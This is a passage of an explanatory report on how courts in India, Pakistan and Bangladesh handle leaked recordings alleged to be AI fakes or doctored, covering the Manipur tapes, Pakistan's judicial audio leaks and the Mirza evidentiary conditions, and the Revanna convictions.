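The government asked for time to get its own test, and the Court agreed in February 2025. The Central Forensic Science Laboratory in Guwahati, in neighbouring Assam, did the first test. In May the Court found the laboratory's report unsatisfactory and wanted another. Three months later, the judges were still asking where the new report was, according to The Week's *Why FSL report on probe over alleged audio clips* (2025).

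On 19 August the judges called the whole forensic exercise "misdirected", according to NDTV's *Forensic Exercise On Audio Clips "Misdirected"*. They said they had wanted a voice comparison, not an opinion on authenticity. Six days later, in *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India* (2025), the Supreme Court of India sent the clips to the National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU), a central government institution in Gujarat, and asked for both.

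NFSU went on to produce three reports.

| Laboratory and date | What it examined | Finding on editing | Finding on the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Labs, January 2025 | The recording of about 48 minutes | Continuous | 93% probability that it is Singh |
| CFSL Guwahati, 2025 | Clips from the state police | Addressed authenticity, to the Court's annoyance | "No clear finding", in the Court's words |
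| NFSU, 10 October 2025 | Four short clips, according to the trust | Altered, and not the original source recording | No opinion, because the clips were unfit for comparison |
| NFSU, 30 March 2026 | The 48-minute recording | Edited and cut from something longer, but no deepfake or AI-based editing | No conclusive finding |
| NFSU, 30 July 2026 | A recording of 2 hours 26 minutes | Manipulated, according to the government's lawyer | None in the government's argument, as NDTV reported it |

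None of the official findings described in court rules out Singh as the speaker. In October 2025, NFSU could not compare the voices and declined to say whether they were similar or dissimilar, which is not evidence either way. The Tribune was therefore wrong to describe the finding as "virtually" a clean chit, meaning an exoneration.

Yadav reports in *Manipur violence* that in March NFSU found that the recording was edited but found no deepfake. This helps the trust more than the word "edited" suggests, because it counts against the idea that somebody generated the conversation with a voice clone. A mimic or misleading cuts could still explain the recording.

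#### Which files the police sent

In an affidavit that November, the trust offered an explanation for the October result, alleging that Manipur's police had sent the laboratory only four clips. The Wire's *Kuki Rights Body Reiterates Demand for Court-monitored Probe Into 'Manipur Tapes'* gives their lengths as 30 seconds, 36 seconds, 1 minute 28 seconds and 1 minute 47 seconds. Together they make up about 9 per cent of the 48-minute 46-second recording that the trust had already filed with the Court.

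The judges said they were a "little disturbed", and in January 2026 the Supreme Court of India, in *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India* (2026), sent NFSU the full 48 minutes of recordings. The allegation doesn't prove that the police were protecting their former minister, since an officer might have sent the clips circulating online. But the mistake caused a delay of several months, and the Court had relied on the state to choose the evidence.

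NFSU had also rejected samples of Singh's real voice from Doordarshan, the state broadcaster, as "processed", according to India Today NE's *Kuki rights body challenges NFSU forensic report on Biren Singh audio*. Broadcasters routinely process sound, so this objection could apply to most public recordings of any politician. A sample taken directly from Singh would avoid the problem. The judges raised that possibility on 6 April 2026, but at the next hearing they told the state to supply recordings already accepted as his.

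#### What the trust's side cut

Bhushan, for the trust, told the judges on 6 April that one of the Meitei leaders at a meeting with Singh had recorded it on a phone, then removed his own voice for safety, shortening the recording from 54 minutes to 48. The Supreme Court of India's *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India* (2026) asked why NFSU couldn't at least compare the untampered parts, and whether the trust could provide the whole recording.

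It was a good question, because cutting out one man's words doesn't change another man's voice. The government's lawyer, Aishwarya Bhati, brought NFSU's answer on 30 April. According to Yadav, she said there were variations throughout the recording and "untampered portions cannot be reliably identified". That would be a good reason to refuse if software had altered the whole recording, but not if the variations came only from cuts or from a phone moving in somebody's pocket. It isn't clear from Bhati's summary which of these happened.

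At the same hearing, Bhushan offered a full recording. It was now 2 hours 26 minutes long, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India* (2026), and had been copied from the original device onto a pen drive.

Three weeks earlier he had put the original at 54 minutes, but he was passing on what a source had told him and may have been misinformed. Still, the longer figure means the first version left out about 97 minutes, two-thirds of the recording. Removing one person's voice could explain a six-minute gap much more easily than a 97-minute one. The missing part may have been irrelevant, but a court that has to rule out tampering needs to hear from whoever made the cuts.

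That person has good reason to stay anonymous. Bhushan said that identifying the source would put them "into the line of fire", and the trust's chairman told The Wire that he had gone into hiding because Manipur's police were hounding him. India's witness protection scheme, in place since 2018, can conceal a witness's identity, but it relies on the local police, whom this witness may fear most, to assess the threat.

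Justice Vinod Chandran raised a different difficulty when he asked what value a secret recording of a private meeting would have as evidence. *Malkani* largely settles this question. Secrecy alone doesn't make a recording inadmissible, and a participant who recorded the meeting could testify to everything the law requires, but he would have to come forward to do so.

#### The hearing of August 2026

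NFSU's six-page report on the long recording is dated 30 July 2026. On 7 August, Bhati told the Court that the recordings were manipulated and asked it to dismiss the petition with costs. She said the long version contained 41 alterations.

Bakshi's headline reported NFSU's finding of manipulation, but the figure of 41 alterations came from Bhati, who cited a different laboratory. According to Yadav (2026), in *Audio clip linking former Manipur CM Biren Singh to Manipur violence*, Bhati said she had spoken to a doctor at a CFSL and asked for a letter. She said, "41 alterations, I am told." The figure means little without an explanation of what counted as an alteration. Forty-one deleted sentences would seriously undermine the recording, but changes in background noise might only show that the phone moved.

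The Court gave both sides copies of the report and adjourned, as NDTV reported in *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated*. The Court did not dismiss the petition or order an investigation.

The trust's best argument is that investigators should decide whether a tape is genuine, and that an inconclusive test shouldn't prevent them from starting. If Bhushan's account is right, several people attended the meeting. An investigator could question them separately, check visitor records and phone locations, and ask Singh for his diary. Any of these might reveal more than another examination of the audio.

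The government's lawyers replied that the trust should have gone to the High Court first and that Manipur was now peaceful. Ordering an inquiry into a chief minister because of an edited tape from a hidden source is also risky, since a forger could exploit the precedent. But opening an inquiry has to require less evidence than a conviction, because investigators need the inquiry to gather that evidence.

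### The Patiala police recording

In early December 2025, shortly before elections to rural councils in Punjab, opposition politicians publicised a recording of what they said was a conference call among senior police officers in the city of Patiala. The voices discussed stopping opposition candidates from filing nomination papers. Patiala's police called the recording an AI fake, and the opposition went to the Punjab and Haryana High Court.

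Police usually seize a disputed recording, choose a laboratory and deliver the file. In this case the police were the accused, and the state laboratory belonged to the same government as the police. PTC News reported that the chief justice agreed to use the central laboratory in Chandigarh instead after a lawyer for Congress objected.

Moving the test out of the state government's control was sensible, though AAP could object that the BJP-led centre runs the Chandigarh laboratory. The Manipur case suggests that a judge should also have the party that produced the recording hand over the longest version directly, because a new laboratory is little help if the same police force decides which files it receives.

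Voting took place on 14 December, less than two weeks after the recording appeared. If officers had blocked candidates from filing papers, a later finding that the call was genuine could support a prosecution or a challenge to the result, but it couldn't put those candidates back on the 14 December ballot.

### A voice-cloning claim in the Delhi High Court

A commercial dispute provides the clearest recent example of a judge handling a claim of voice cloning. BPTP, a property company suing several defendants in the Delhi High Court, alleged that one of them had phoned its representative after a court order of 3 September 2026 and demanded money. It offered a recording of about 12 minutes as evidence.

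The defendant, who appeared without a lawyer, denied that the conversation had taken place. He said the recording could be a clone of his voice, given how advanced the technology had become, and asked for a forensic test. *AI-Generated Voice Claim* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported on 29 September that the court had agreed.

webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026) reports that Justice Tushar Rao Gedela ordered a forensic examination of the recorded call. He made no finding about whether the call was real. He directed the court's registrar to seal a copy of the recording and send it to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory attached to the Central Bureau of Investigation. The laboratory was also to receive the original recording and the device that made it, and to determine the hash. He gave the examiners four weeks to report and listed the case for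 2 November. He also told the defendant to stay silent about the case in the meantime, as the defendant had offered to do.

These directions were better than the early ones in the Manipur case because they included the device. An examiner with the phone can inspect the file as it was first saved and look for other versions. The alleged call was also less than four weeks old when the court's order became public, so there had been little time for evidence to disappear.

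BPTP's position is also much stronger than a leaker's because its named representative says he was on the call and can testify about it. Phone records could provide another check without audio analysis. If neither phone company has a record of a call that day, BPTP will have a serious problem unless the two men used an internet calling app. If the records show a 12-minute call, the defendant will have to explain what they talked about.

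### Laboratory time and political time

Singh resigned on 9 February 2025, about six months after the Manipur recording became public and six days after the Supreme Court gave the government time for its first official test. The tapes may have weakened him, but he was also facing a revolt in his own party, so his resignation is poor evidence of how much they mattered. The central government then ruled Manipur directly for a year, until a new chief minister took office on 4 February 2026. By the August 2026 hearing, 18 months after the Court allowed time for the first test, no official laboratory had given a clear public answer about whose voice was on the recording.

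The examinations account for 219 of the 550 days of delay. NFSU took 46 days from the Court's order to its first report, 82 days for the second and 91 for the third. Much of the rest went on the unsatisfactory Guwahati test, the wait for a replacement, and arguments over which recording to examine. If the trust had provided the long version in 2024 and the police had forwarded everything they had, one examination might have been enough.

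The delay hurt both sides. Singh spent his last months in office under an accusation that no official laboratory had tested. After he left, the trust still did not have the court-supervised investigation it had wanted from the beginning, because there was no result.

Courts can act faster when they require less evidence. A judge in Jalandhar ordered the disputed clip of Atishi removed from social media eight days after it appeared, relying on a laboratory report that the other side said it had no chance to challenge. A fast order protects a victim of fabrication, but it suppresses an authentic recording if the laboratory is wrong.

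### Who has to prove it

Indian law generally puts the burden of proof on the party asserting a fact, and *Ram Singh* requires the party relying on a recording to rule out tampering. A politician who claims a recording was made with AI therefore doesn't have to prove it. In a criminal trial, the accused only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. The prosecution can still overcome a denial with other evidence, as it did in the case of Prajwal Revanna, a former member of parliament whom a Bengaluru court convicted in 2025.

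The burden of proof changes if the politician makes a more specific claim. Someone who says they were abroad on the day of a recorded meeting has to support that, because an alibi is a separate fact that they are best placed to prove.

Requiring a party to rule out "every possibility of tampering" made sense when doctoring a tape took skill and usually left traces. Now that party may have to rule out a clone that even an expert can't be sure of detecting. If courts applied the standard literally, they could admit hardly any recording that the speaker denied. Judges will probably have to settle for strong evidence of authenticity from several sources, such as a witness, a device and phone records.

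Neither the Supreme Court in the Manipur case nor the Delhi High Court in the BPTP case set a threshold for claiming fabrication. The chief minister's office didn't have to say which words were false before the trust had to find an expert. The BPTP defendant got a test by pointing only to what the technology could do. The 2023 evidence act contains no special standard for AI claims, and no official body in India appears to have issued one.

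A proposed addition to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which the rules' advisory committee held in reserve, is a possible model. A person who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence for a court to find that it might be one. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

A threshold like this would stop people from delaying a case with a bare denial, but it could be unfair to an innocent person. The victim of a good voice clone has no original recording to produce and may not be able to afford an expert. The BPTP defendant had no lawyer. Requiring proof of synthesis at the outset would favour wealthy litigants, including political parties.

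It would be fairer to require a sworn statement from anyone who claims a recording is fabricated. The person would have to say whether the conversation took place, which words they deny, and where they were at the time, with a penalty for lying. This would usually be easy for an innocent person but riskier for a guilty one. Judges could also make the loser pay for the test. In the Manipur case the Court charged the examinations to the central government, so neither the politician who called the tape doctored nor the people who had cut it paid for them.

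## Courts and commissions in Pakistan

Judges in Pakistan have often had to decide what to do about recordings of other judges. They have overturned verdicts and ended careers after such recordings appeared, but have usually avoided ruling on whether the recordings were genuine.

### The Malik Qayyum tapes

In April 1999, while Nawaz Sharif was prime minister, Justice Malik Qayyum of the Lahore High Court convicted Benazir Bhutto and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, of taking kickbacks from a Swiss company. They received five-year prison sentences and a fine of $8.6 million, according to The Irish Times' *Court sets aside Bhutto corruption conviction, orders a new trial*.

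In February 2001 Britain's Sunday Times reported that a senior Pakistani intelligence officer had taped Qayyum talking to Sharif's law minister and to the head of Sharif's anti-corruption bureau. In the published transcripts, the officials pressed the judge to hurry the trial and convict. Qayyum and the officials denied that the conversations took place, according to Al Bawaba's *Bhutto's Party in Pakistan Demands Action over Tapes*.

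The Supreme Court heard the couple's appeal that month. Zardari's lawyer argued that the court should consider the tapes because they concerned the judiciary's credibility. According to Al Bawaba's *Bhutto Appeal Begins in Pakistan*, the judges said they would ask for the state's position before deciding whether to admit the tapes as evidence. On 6 April all seven judges set aside the convictions and ordered a retrial. Their three-line order gave no reasons, and the court had still not provided any late that month, according to Frontline's *The judiciary strikes back?* (2001).

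Before the Supreme Court explained why it had ordered a retrial, INR's *Pakistan the Lady Ponders* (2001), a brief by the US State Department's intelligence bureau, attributed the decision largely to the wiretap evidence. The court later said that the trial record was enough to show Qayyum's bias, so it did not need to decide whether the tapes were genuine. The tapes may still have made the judges read that record more suspiciously, but the ruling set no precedent for admitting an intercepted call.

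The ruling called for a retrial, not an acquittal, and Haider (2001), in *Pakistan*, reported that the prosecution might be able to add evidence at that stage. Qayyum resigned from the bench and became Pakistan's attorney general in 2007.

### The video of Judge Arshad Malik

In December 2018 Arshad Malik, a judge in an accountability (anti-corruption) court, sentenced Nawaz Sharif to seven years in prison in a case concerning the Al-Azizia steel mill in Saudi Arabia. At a press conference in Lahore on 6 July 2019, Sharif's daughter, Maryam Nawaz, played a secretly filmed video of Malik talking to Nasir Butt, a PML-N supporter.

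In the video, Malik appears to say that there was no proof of corruption against Sharif, that unnamed people forced him to convict by showing him a compromising video of himself, and that guilt had since given him nightmares. Maryam Nawaz said the conviction could not stand.

The next day Malik issued a statement calling the video false and denying that anyone had pressured him. He said Sharif's associates had offered him bribes and threatened him during the trial. But he also admitted knowing Butt, and complained that the video twisted remarks he had made on different occasions and took them out of context. This conceded that at least some of the words were his, so a laboratory only had to determine whether somebody had joined or cut them.

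Days later Malik gave the Islamabad High Court an affidavit with a fuller account. He said that people acting for Sharif had obtained an old video of him, secretly filmed in Multan, and used it to blackmail him. He also said that he visited Sharif at home in April 2019 and then met Sharif's son Hussain in Saudi Arabia. According to Malik, Hussain offered him 500 million rupees to resign and say that he had convicted Sharif under duress. Sharif's side denied trying to bribe or blackmail him.

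In the video, Malik appears to describe blackmail by people who wanted Sharif convicted, but in the affidavit he alleged blackmail by people who wanted him to say that the conviction was forced. Both accounts could be partly true if more than one group had the compromising video. Either way, Malik was an unreliable witness to his own state of mind, because he had a strong reason to please whoever he feared most at the time.

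The government removed Malik from the accountability court at the High Court's request, and in July 2020 the Lahore High Court dismissed him from the judiciary. His own affidavit was enough to justify the dismissal, because in it he admitted that he had privately met a man he had convicted and had not reported the bribes and threats he said he had received. He died in December 2020.

Three years later the Islamabad High Court overturned Sharif's conviction, as OCCRP's *Pakistan Court Overturns ex-PM Nawaz Sharif's Last Graft Conviction* (2023) reported. His lawyers had chosen not to rely on the video, so the acquittal does not show that it was genuine.

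### The *Mirza* conditions

Soon after the press conference, several citizens asked the Supreme Court to investigate Malik's video. The Court declined in August 2019, in *Ishtiaq Ahmed Mirza v. Federation of Pakistan*, because Sharif's appeal was already before the High Court. According to Dawn's *Judge's tape to benefit Nawaz if verified* (2019), the Court also warned that relying on any recording without a forensic test was becoming "more and more unsafe."

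The judges then drew about twenty conditions for audio and video evidence from earlier cases. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Main conditions | Could an anonymous leak meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The person who made the recording testifies and produces it. Whoever offers it discloses where and when they got it. Nobody made it as a trap to obtain evidence. | No, because nobody admits to making it |
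| Integrity | It is the actual record made at the time, it is clear enough to follow, and evidence rules out any possibility of tampering. | Very unlikely, because the public has only a copy, and often only part of the conversation |
| Identification | The maker, or somebody else who knows the voice, identifies the speakers. | Yes, if the voice is well known |
| Custody | The party proves safe custody from the making of the recording until it reaches court. Somebody independent supervises the transcript. | No, because the history starts with an unknown account |
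| Expert report | A forensic examination supports the recording. A report from the Punjab Forensic Science Agency is admissible without further proof. | Perhaps, but the examiner would be testing a copy |

An anonymous leak therefore fails on source and custody even if every word of it is real, and no laboratory can repair that.

The video of Malik had a much better chance of being admitted. Butt could have testified about making it, and Malik had admitted talking to him. The condition about traps would still have been a problem, because Butt apparently filmed the judge to obtain evidence. Read literally, this condition would exclude most bribery stings, although a sting may be the only way to catch a careful official. India's Supreme Court took the opposite view when it admitted the police tape in *Malkani*.

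The Punjab agency's special status is also a problem because the provincial government runs the agency. In 2019 that government belonged to PTI, which had replaced the PML-N in power, so a PML-N supporter would have had little faith in a finding that Malik's video was doctored.

It isn't clear how strictly the conditions bind other courts. Sharif asked the Supreme Court to review its judgment. In December, the journalist Hasnaat Malik (2019) reported in *‘Arshad Malik video evidence may still be considered in Nawaz case’* that the Court had described its passage on the conditions as only a "compendium" of legal opinion and had left the High Court free to decide whether to admit the video.

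Lawyers and judges have nevertheless used the compendium as a checklist. The Sindh High Court quoted it in a criminal appeal that involved recordings on a USB drive. Before seizing the drive, the police had held an unexplained "inquiry" based on it, and an officer had taken witness statements that the prosecution never produced. The judges concluded that they could not rule out manipulation of the evidence. In a murder appeal before the same court, the defence argued that a filmed confession was inadmissible because the police superintendent who had arranged it never testified.

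The *Mirza* conditions could soon affect far more cases, because the Supreme Court encouraged police to film their searches and arrests in *Zahid Sarfaraz Gill*, a drugs case. A case note from a Lahore law school, *Zahid Sarfaraz Gill v. The State* (2024), argues that any new law on such filming should satisfy *Mirza* and also protect privacy. Police can prepare to meet the conditions by naming the officer with the camera and sealing the memory card.

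*Mirza* contains two standards for doubt. Under the list, a party must rule out "any possibility" of tampering, much as in India under *Ram Singh*. Elsewhere the judges said a "realistic" doubt can destroy a recording's credibility. The realistic standard is more workable because it lets a judge ask what makes fabrication likely in a given case, instead of accepting that AI could have made almost anything.

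### The leaks of 2023

In early 2023 Pakistan's government and its Supreme Court were fighting over when to hold provincial elections. The government wanted to delay them, while Chief Justice Umar Ata Bandial was hearing a case about the 90-day constitutional deadline. A series of leaked calls then embarrassed judges whom the government considered friendly to PTI.

Qazi describes the main recordings. In one from February, a man said to be Pervaiz Elahi, a former chief minister of Punjab, tried to get a corruption case put before Justice Mazahar Naqvi of the Supreme Court. Another clip was allegedly a call between Elahi and Naqvi. In a March recording, a man said to be PTI's Fawad Chaudhry asked his brother to tell Naqvi about a "loaded truck", which listeners took to mean a large bribe. In a fairly harmless call in April, Bandial's mother-in-law and the wife of a PTI lawyer worried about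 Bandial and their children, and complained about the government.

The last important leak, on 29 April, concerned Najam us Saqib, the son of former chief justice Saqib Nisar. Two American laboratories had earlier disagreed about a recording of Nisar himself. In one of the new clips, a PTI candidate named Abuzar Chaddhar thanked Najam for helping him win the party's nomination. In another, Najam and a third man discussed what Chaddhar owed for it. Nisar accepted that the voice was his son's but said the facts were doctored. He admitted recommending Chaddhar, which was legal, and denied that anyone had paid. PTI cleared everyone within a day and never published the details of its investigation.

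#### A commission that met once

On 19 May 2023 the government appointed three judges to investigate the leaks, led by Justice Qazi Faez Isa, who was next in line to be chief justice. Qazi recounts that officials had spied on Isa and his family to build a case that he had hidden assets.

The commission's terms covered whether the recordings were genuine and what they implied about judicial independence. The government asked it to find out who was responsible if the audio was fabricated, but not who had tapped the phones if it was real. Imran Khan objected to this omission.

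The commission held a hearing on 22 May. It invited the public to send information, asked the attorney general for transcripts, and sought the name of a forensic agency that could test any disputed recordings. This was an efficient way to begin because calls that both speakers accepted would not need testing, but it put the burden on people who might not want to confirm a private conversation.

By leaving the source of the recordings out of the inquiry, the government made it harder for the commission to answer even the question it was asked. The source matters for more than privacy, because the person who made a recording may hold the complete original and may have a reason to edit it. There is still a reasonable argument for examining the content first, since litigants need to know if a judge was selling verdicts, regardless of who made the recording.

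On 26 May, a week after the government created the commission, five Supreme Court judges suspended it. Khan and the president of the Supreme Court Bar Association, who also featured in one of the leaks, were among those who had challenged it. They argued that only the Supreme Judicial Council, the body of senior judges that disciplines other judges, could investigate judges' conduct. The court also objected that nobody had asked the chief justice's permission to use serving judges.

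Chief Justice Bandial sat on the panel that suspended the inquiry and refused the government's request to withdraw. The government had good reason to object to his role, because the inquiry covered a call involving his mother-in-law. Bandial also had good reason to object to the inquiry, because ministers had hand-picked judges to investigate colleagues who were ruling on the government's conduct.

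Isa became chief justice that September and served for 13 months, but the commission never resumed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed the challenges as pointless, since Isa had retired and the commission's other two members had joined the court.

Naqvi resigned in January 2024. In March the Supreme Judicial Council found him guilty of misconduct, and the president removed him, which Qazi says had never happened to a Supreme Court judge before. The leaks had prompted complaints against him, but he also faced allegations about property and money, so his removal doesn't show that the calls were genuine.

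### The case about who was listening

A parliamentary committee summoned Najam us Saqib and said the Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) had confirmed his voice in the clips. On 31 May 2023 he asked the Islamabad High Court to stop the committee and to declare the recording of private calls unconstitutional, raising a question the commission had left out. Justice Babar Sattar suspended the summons and told the government to explain who could record calls and under what law. The committee met the next day anyway, and its chairman said no court could interfere with parliament.

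Bushra Bibi brought a similar case that September. The FIA was investigating a clip in which a voice attributed to her asked Zulfi Bukhari, an adviser to Khan, to sell watches Khan had received as state gifts. The agency summoned her for a voice comparison, and Sattar suspended that summons too. His order protected her from having to help investigators use a possibly illegal recording, but it also meant that nobody obtained a reliable sample for testing the voice.

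The government's lawyers told Sattar that it had not authorised any agency to intercept calls, and suggested that "hostile agencies" were behind the leaks. He found it hard to believe that outsiders could record the country's highest offices without the state's knowledge. The Intelligence Bureau offered to explain privately in his chambers. The office of the prime minister, the civilian in charge of the agencies, said that it didn't interfere in their operations.

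In March 2024 Sattar and five colleagues wrote to the Supreme Judicial Council, alleging that intelligence operatives were intimidating judges. Two days later, four official bodies, including the FIA and the telecommunications regulator, asked him to leave the case because he had signed the letter. None could explain how the letter's allegations concerned them. Sattar dismissed the requests as an attempt to intimidate him and ordered the officials who had approved them to pay fines personally.

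His two main orders followed quickly:

- On 29 May he barred the agencies from surveillance without a judge's warrant, and telecom companies from letting anyone use their equipment for it.
- On 25 June, after the companies had described the interception system, he wrote that either the agencies never intercepted calls or they did so unlawfully. He held that the prime minister and cabinet would be collectively and individually responsible for any illegal mass surveillance, and gave the prime minister six weeks to report on who ran the system.

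Sattar's court never examined the prime minister's report. The government appealed on 5 July, and three days later it gave the ISI formal permission to intercept calls. On 19 August the Supreme Court suspended the June order and told Sattar to stop hearing the case.

The government had a fair procedural argument. The parliamentary committee had ceased to exist when parliament dissolved in August 2023, so Najam's original complaint was over, and the government said that Sattar had gone far beyond it. But Bushra Bibi was still challenging a criminal investigation based on a leaked call, and the interception system was still in place. The government also said that Sattar's orders were hampering terrorism investigations. That is a serious concern, though hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that nobody was intercepting calls. Agencies could get warrants for terrorism cases, but none had ever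 obtained one.

The two Supreme Court judges who heard the appeal seemed to disagree. Naeem Akhtar Afghan, who had served on Isa's commission, lamented that nobody in Pakistan wanted to uncover the truth. Amin-ud-Din Khan suggested that the people on the calls might have recorded and leaked them themselves. The Court later replaced the two judges with a five-judge panel that did not include Afghan. Qazi, writing in July 2025, knew of no further progress.

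#### The new constitutional court

In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which created a Federal Constitutional Court to take over constitutional disputes from the Supreme Court, including appeals from constitutional petitions in the High Courts. Najam and Bushra Bibi had brought petitions of this kind, so the government's appeal falls to the new court. The court decided 8,735 cases in its first year, according to Radio Pakistan's *Federal Constitutional Court completes first year, decides 8,735 cases* (2026).

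Its first chief justice is Amin-ud-Din Khan, who had raised the possibility that the speakers leaked their own calls, a sensible question to ask about any phone call. The president appointed him and the other founding judges on the prime minister's advice, so the government defending the interception system also chose the court's first members. This doesn't show how they would rule, but it gives anyone who loses a surveillance case there an easy reason to doubt the result.

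People have also challenged the ISI's new permission in the High Courts of Lahore, Islamabad and Sindh. Those cases raise the issue more directly than the audio leaks did, because the judges don't need to know who made any particular recording to decide whether the government can authorise interception without a warrant.

### When the best witness is the eavesdropper

If an agency intercepted a minister's call and somebody leaked ninety seconds of it, the agency could quickly settle most of the dispute by producing the full recording, the two phone numbers, the date, and the name of the officer who ran the tap. This would satisfy most of the conditions in *Mirza*, but it would also be evidence of a crime if nobody had a warrant. Unauthorised interception carries up to three years in prison under Pakistan's 2013 warrant law, and officials who misuse intercepted material face up to five.

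The agency therefore has good reason to stay silent, and the minister can keep calling the clip fake. The minister's position is also awkward. Zulfi Bukhari called the clip about the watches fake and demanded a forensic test, but Qazi cites later reports that he said the conversation took place on the prime minister's secure line. If those reports are right, Bukhari confirmed the call he had denied when he complained about the tapping.

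An agency that did come forward would not be a neutral witness, because it might have kept only the calls that hurt one party, or altered them. A court would want some protection against changes made after the call, such as a hash computed at interception and held by someone outside the agency.

Some kinds of evidence avoid the problem. Either speaker can testify, and phone records can show whether the call took place. A judge could also offer the technician who ran the tap immunity from prosecution in exchange for the original file, though a junior officer might be too afraid of the agency to accept.

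A better system would record every interception in a log that the agencies couldn't alter and a judge could inspect. The judge could use the log to check whether a warrant existed, and it could also provide proof that a leaked clip matched a real call or that no such interception had taken place. In December 2024 the UN Human Rights Committee urged Pakistan to put surveillance under independent oversight and judicial review. The committee was concerned about privacy, but the same oversight would help people falsely accused on the basis of a fabricated call.

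### Whether to exclude illegal recordings

In a case that Benazir Bhutto brought over her dismissal in 1996, Pakistan's Supreme Court held by six to one that tapping the phones of judges and politicians had no legal basis. It found that such tapping violated the constitutional rights to liberty and privacy, but it did not settle what a court should do with the resulting recordings.

Qazi argues for excluding unlawfully obtained digital material from judicial, disciplinary and administrative proceedings. On this view, a court that uses an illegal tap to punish someone rewards the people who made it and encourages them to make more. The danger is greatest when the targets are judges. An agency with recordings of every judge's family could influence cases without releasing the recordings, because the judges would know what it had.

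The case for admitting illegal recordings is that they may be the only evidence of serious wrongdoing by powerful people. If the Qayyum tapes were genuine, ministers had arranged the conviction of their main opponent, and no official was going to disclose it. Excluding the tapes would then have protected the ministers' privacy but deprived the person they had wronged of that evidence. A court can also admit a recording while the state prosecutes the eavesdropper separately, if it can identify one.

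Excluding leaked recordings from evidence probably deters leakers less than its supporters hope. Most of the 2023 recordings did their damage on television and social media within hours, without being admitted in court. Exclusion would do more to deter investigators who tap phones to win cases. But admitting every recording would be worse in Pakistan, where the state has the best equipment and nobody outside the agencies can see whom they record.

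The fairest compromise may be to bar the state from punishing anyone with a call that its own officers recorded illegally, but to let a defendant use such a recording to show that a trial was rigged if there is good evidence that it is genuine. Under this rule, Bhutto could have relied on the Qayyum tapes, but the FIA could not have used an illegal tap against Bushra Bibi.

Agencies would try to get around the rule by passing recordings to friendly politicians or private complainants, who would say they had found them online. Courts would therefore have to insist on the *Mirza* condition that whoever offers a recording must disclose its source. A real whistleblower would need a way to name the source to the judge alone.

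## Recordings that withstood the charge of fabrication

Courts have convicted two prominent South Asian politicians partly on recordings that their own side called fake. The recordings were videos in a case from the Indian state of Karnataka and intercepted phone calls in a case from Bangladesh. They were convincing mostly because of evidence outside the files themselves.

### The Revanna videos

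Prajwal Revanna, a grandson of former prime minister H. D. Deve Gowda, represented the Karnataka constituency of Hassan in parliament. His party, the Janata Dal (Secular), was allied with the BJP, while Congress governed the state. In April 2024, shortly before Hassan voted, explicit videos spread that appeared to show Revanna sexually assaulting women. His polling agent complained to the police that opponents had circulated doctored videos. A former driver for Revanna said he had copied the clips and given them to a BJP lawyer, who denied releasing them.

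Revanna left for Germany after the vote. Police arrested him at Bengaluru airport when he returned on 31 May, and days later he learned that he had lost his seat.

In the first case to reach a verdict, a 47-year-old woman who worked at his family's farmhouse said he had raped her twice there and once at the family's house in Bengaluru. A special court convicted him on 1 August 2025 and sentenced him to life in prison the next day.

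The man's face is hidden in the video, according to Open Magazine's *Life sentence for Prajwal Revanna in first-of-its-kind rape trial*. Proving that the file was unedited would not have shown that he was Revanna, so the state police's special investigation team needed other evidence to identify him.

| Evidence | What it supports | Does it depend on the video? |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's testimony | Revanna assaulted her, and where | No |
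| DNA on her clothing | Physical contact with Revanna | No |
| Marks on the body | The man in the video is Revanna | Partly: police compared the video with new photographs of him |
| Rooms and floor tiles | Somebody filmed in the family's houses | Partly: police compared the video with the real rooms |
| Voice match | The voice resembles Revanna's | Yes |

After investigators obtained a judge's approval, doctors photographed the parts of Revanna's body visible in the video. The News Minute's *How did the SIT prove Prajwal Revanna’s guilt?* reports that ten marks on the hands and genitals matched those in the video. This is strong evidence against a deepfake, because a forger would rarely have pictures of a politician's genitals, whereas pictures of his face are easy to find.

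The special prosecutor, Ashok Nayak, overstated the strength of the comparison when he told ThePrint that it was "like fingerprint analysis". Fingerprint examiners can draw on large collections of prints from different people. To judge a match between skin marks, an examiner would need to know how often ten marks match by chance in a video of that quality.

The DNA evidence avoids this problem because editing a video cannot put DNA on clothing, but reports differ about the garment. The News Minute describes a petticoat, and Open Magazine's *Prajwal Revanna convicted of rape* says that investigators retrieved it from the site of the assault. Northeast Herald's *Former JDS MP Prajwal Revanna convicted in rape case* describes a saree that the woman had kept. The difference matters for the chain of custody, since a defence lawyer would ask different questions about a garment from the accused's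 property than about one from the complainant's home.

DNA can't show that a woman refused consent, so her testimony was still essential. She was also the best available witness to the video, because Revanna, who had filmed it himself according to ThePrint, was very unlikely to confirm in court that it was authentic.

While the clips were spreading, somebody also held the woman at a farm and forced her to record a video saying that she was all right and had not been kidnapped, according to The News Minute's *Prajwal Revanna convicted of rape in the first case*. If so, a laboratory would have been right to call that video genuine, even though what she said in it was untrue.

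The verdict doesn't authenticate every one of the more than 2,000 clips investigators recovered. Revanna was also the main accused in at least three other cases. He has appealed to the Karnataka High Court, which refused in December 2025 to suspend his sentence in the meantime and does not appear to have decided the appeal. He was still a prisoner in September 2026, when a court sent him to two days of police custody over a phone allegedly found in his cell (James, 2026, *Prajwal Revanna Sent To 2-Day Police Custody Over Recovery Of Mobile Phone*).

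### The Hasina call

Sheikh Hasina governed Bangladesh for 15 years. In July 2024, student protests over quotas for government jobs grew into an uprising, and on 5 August she fled to India. UN investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, while Bangladesh's official gazette recorded about 834 deaths.

A recording of a phone call appeared online in March 2025. In it, a voice attributed to Hasina says she has authorised the security forces to "use lethal weapons" and that "wherever they find [them], they will shoot", as translated in the BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests*. The call took place on 18 July 2024. The other speaker was Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, a relative of Hasina's and mayor of southern Dhaka, according to Al Jazeera's *'Shoot them': Sheikh Hasina ordered firing on Bangladesh protesters in 2024* (2025).

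#### Where the recording came from

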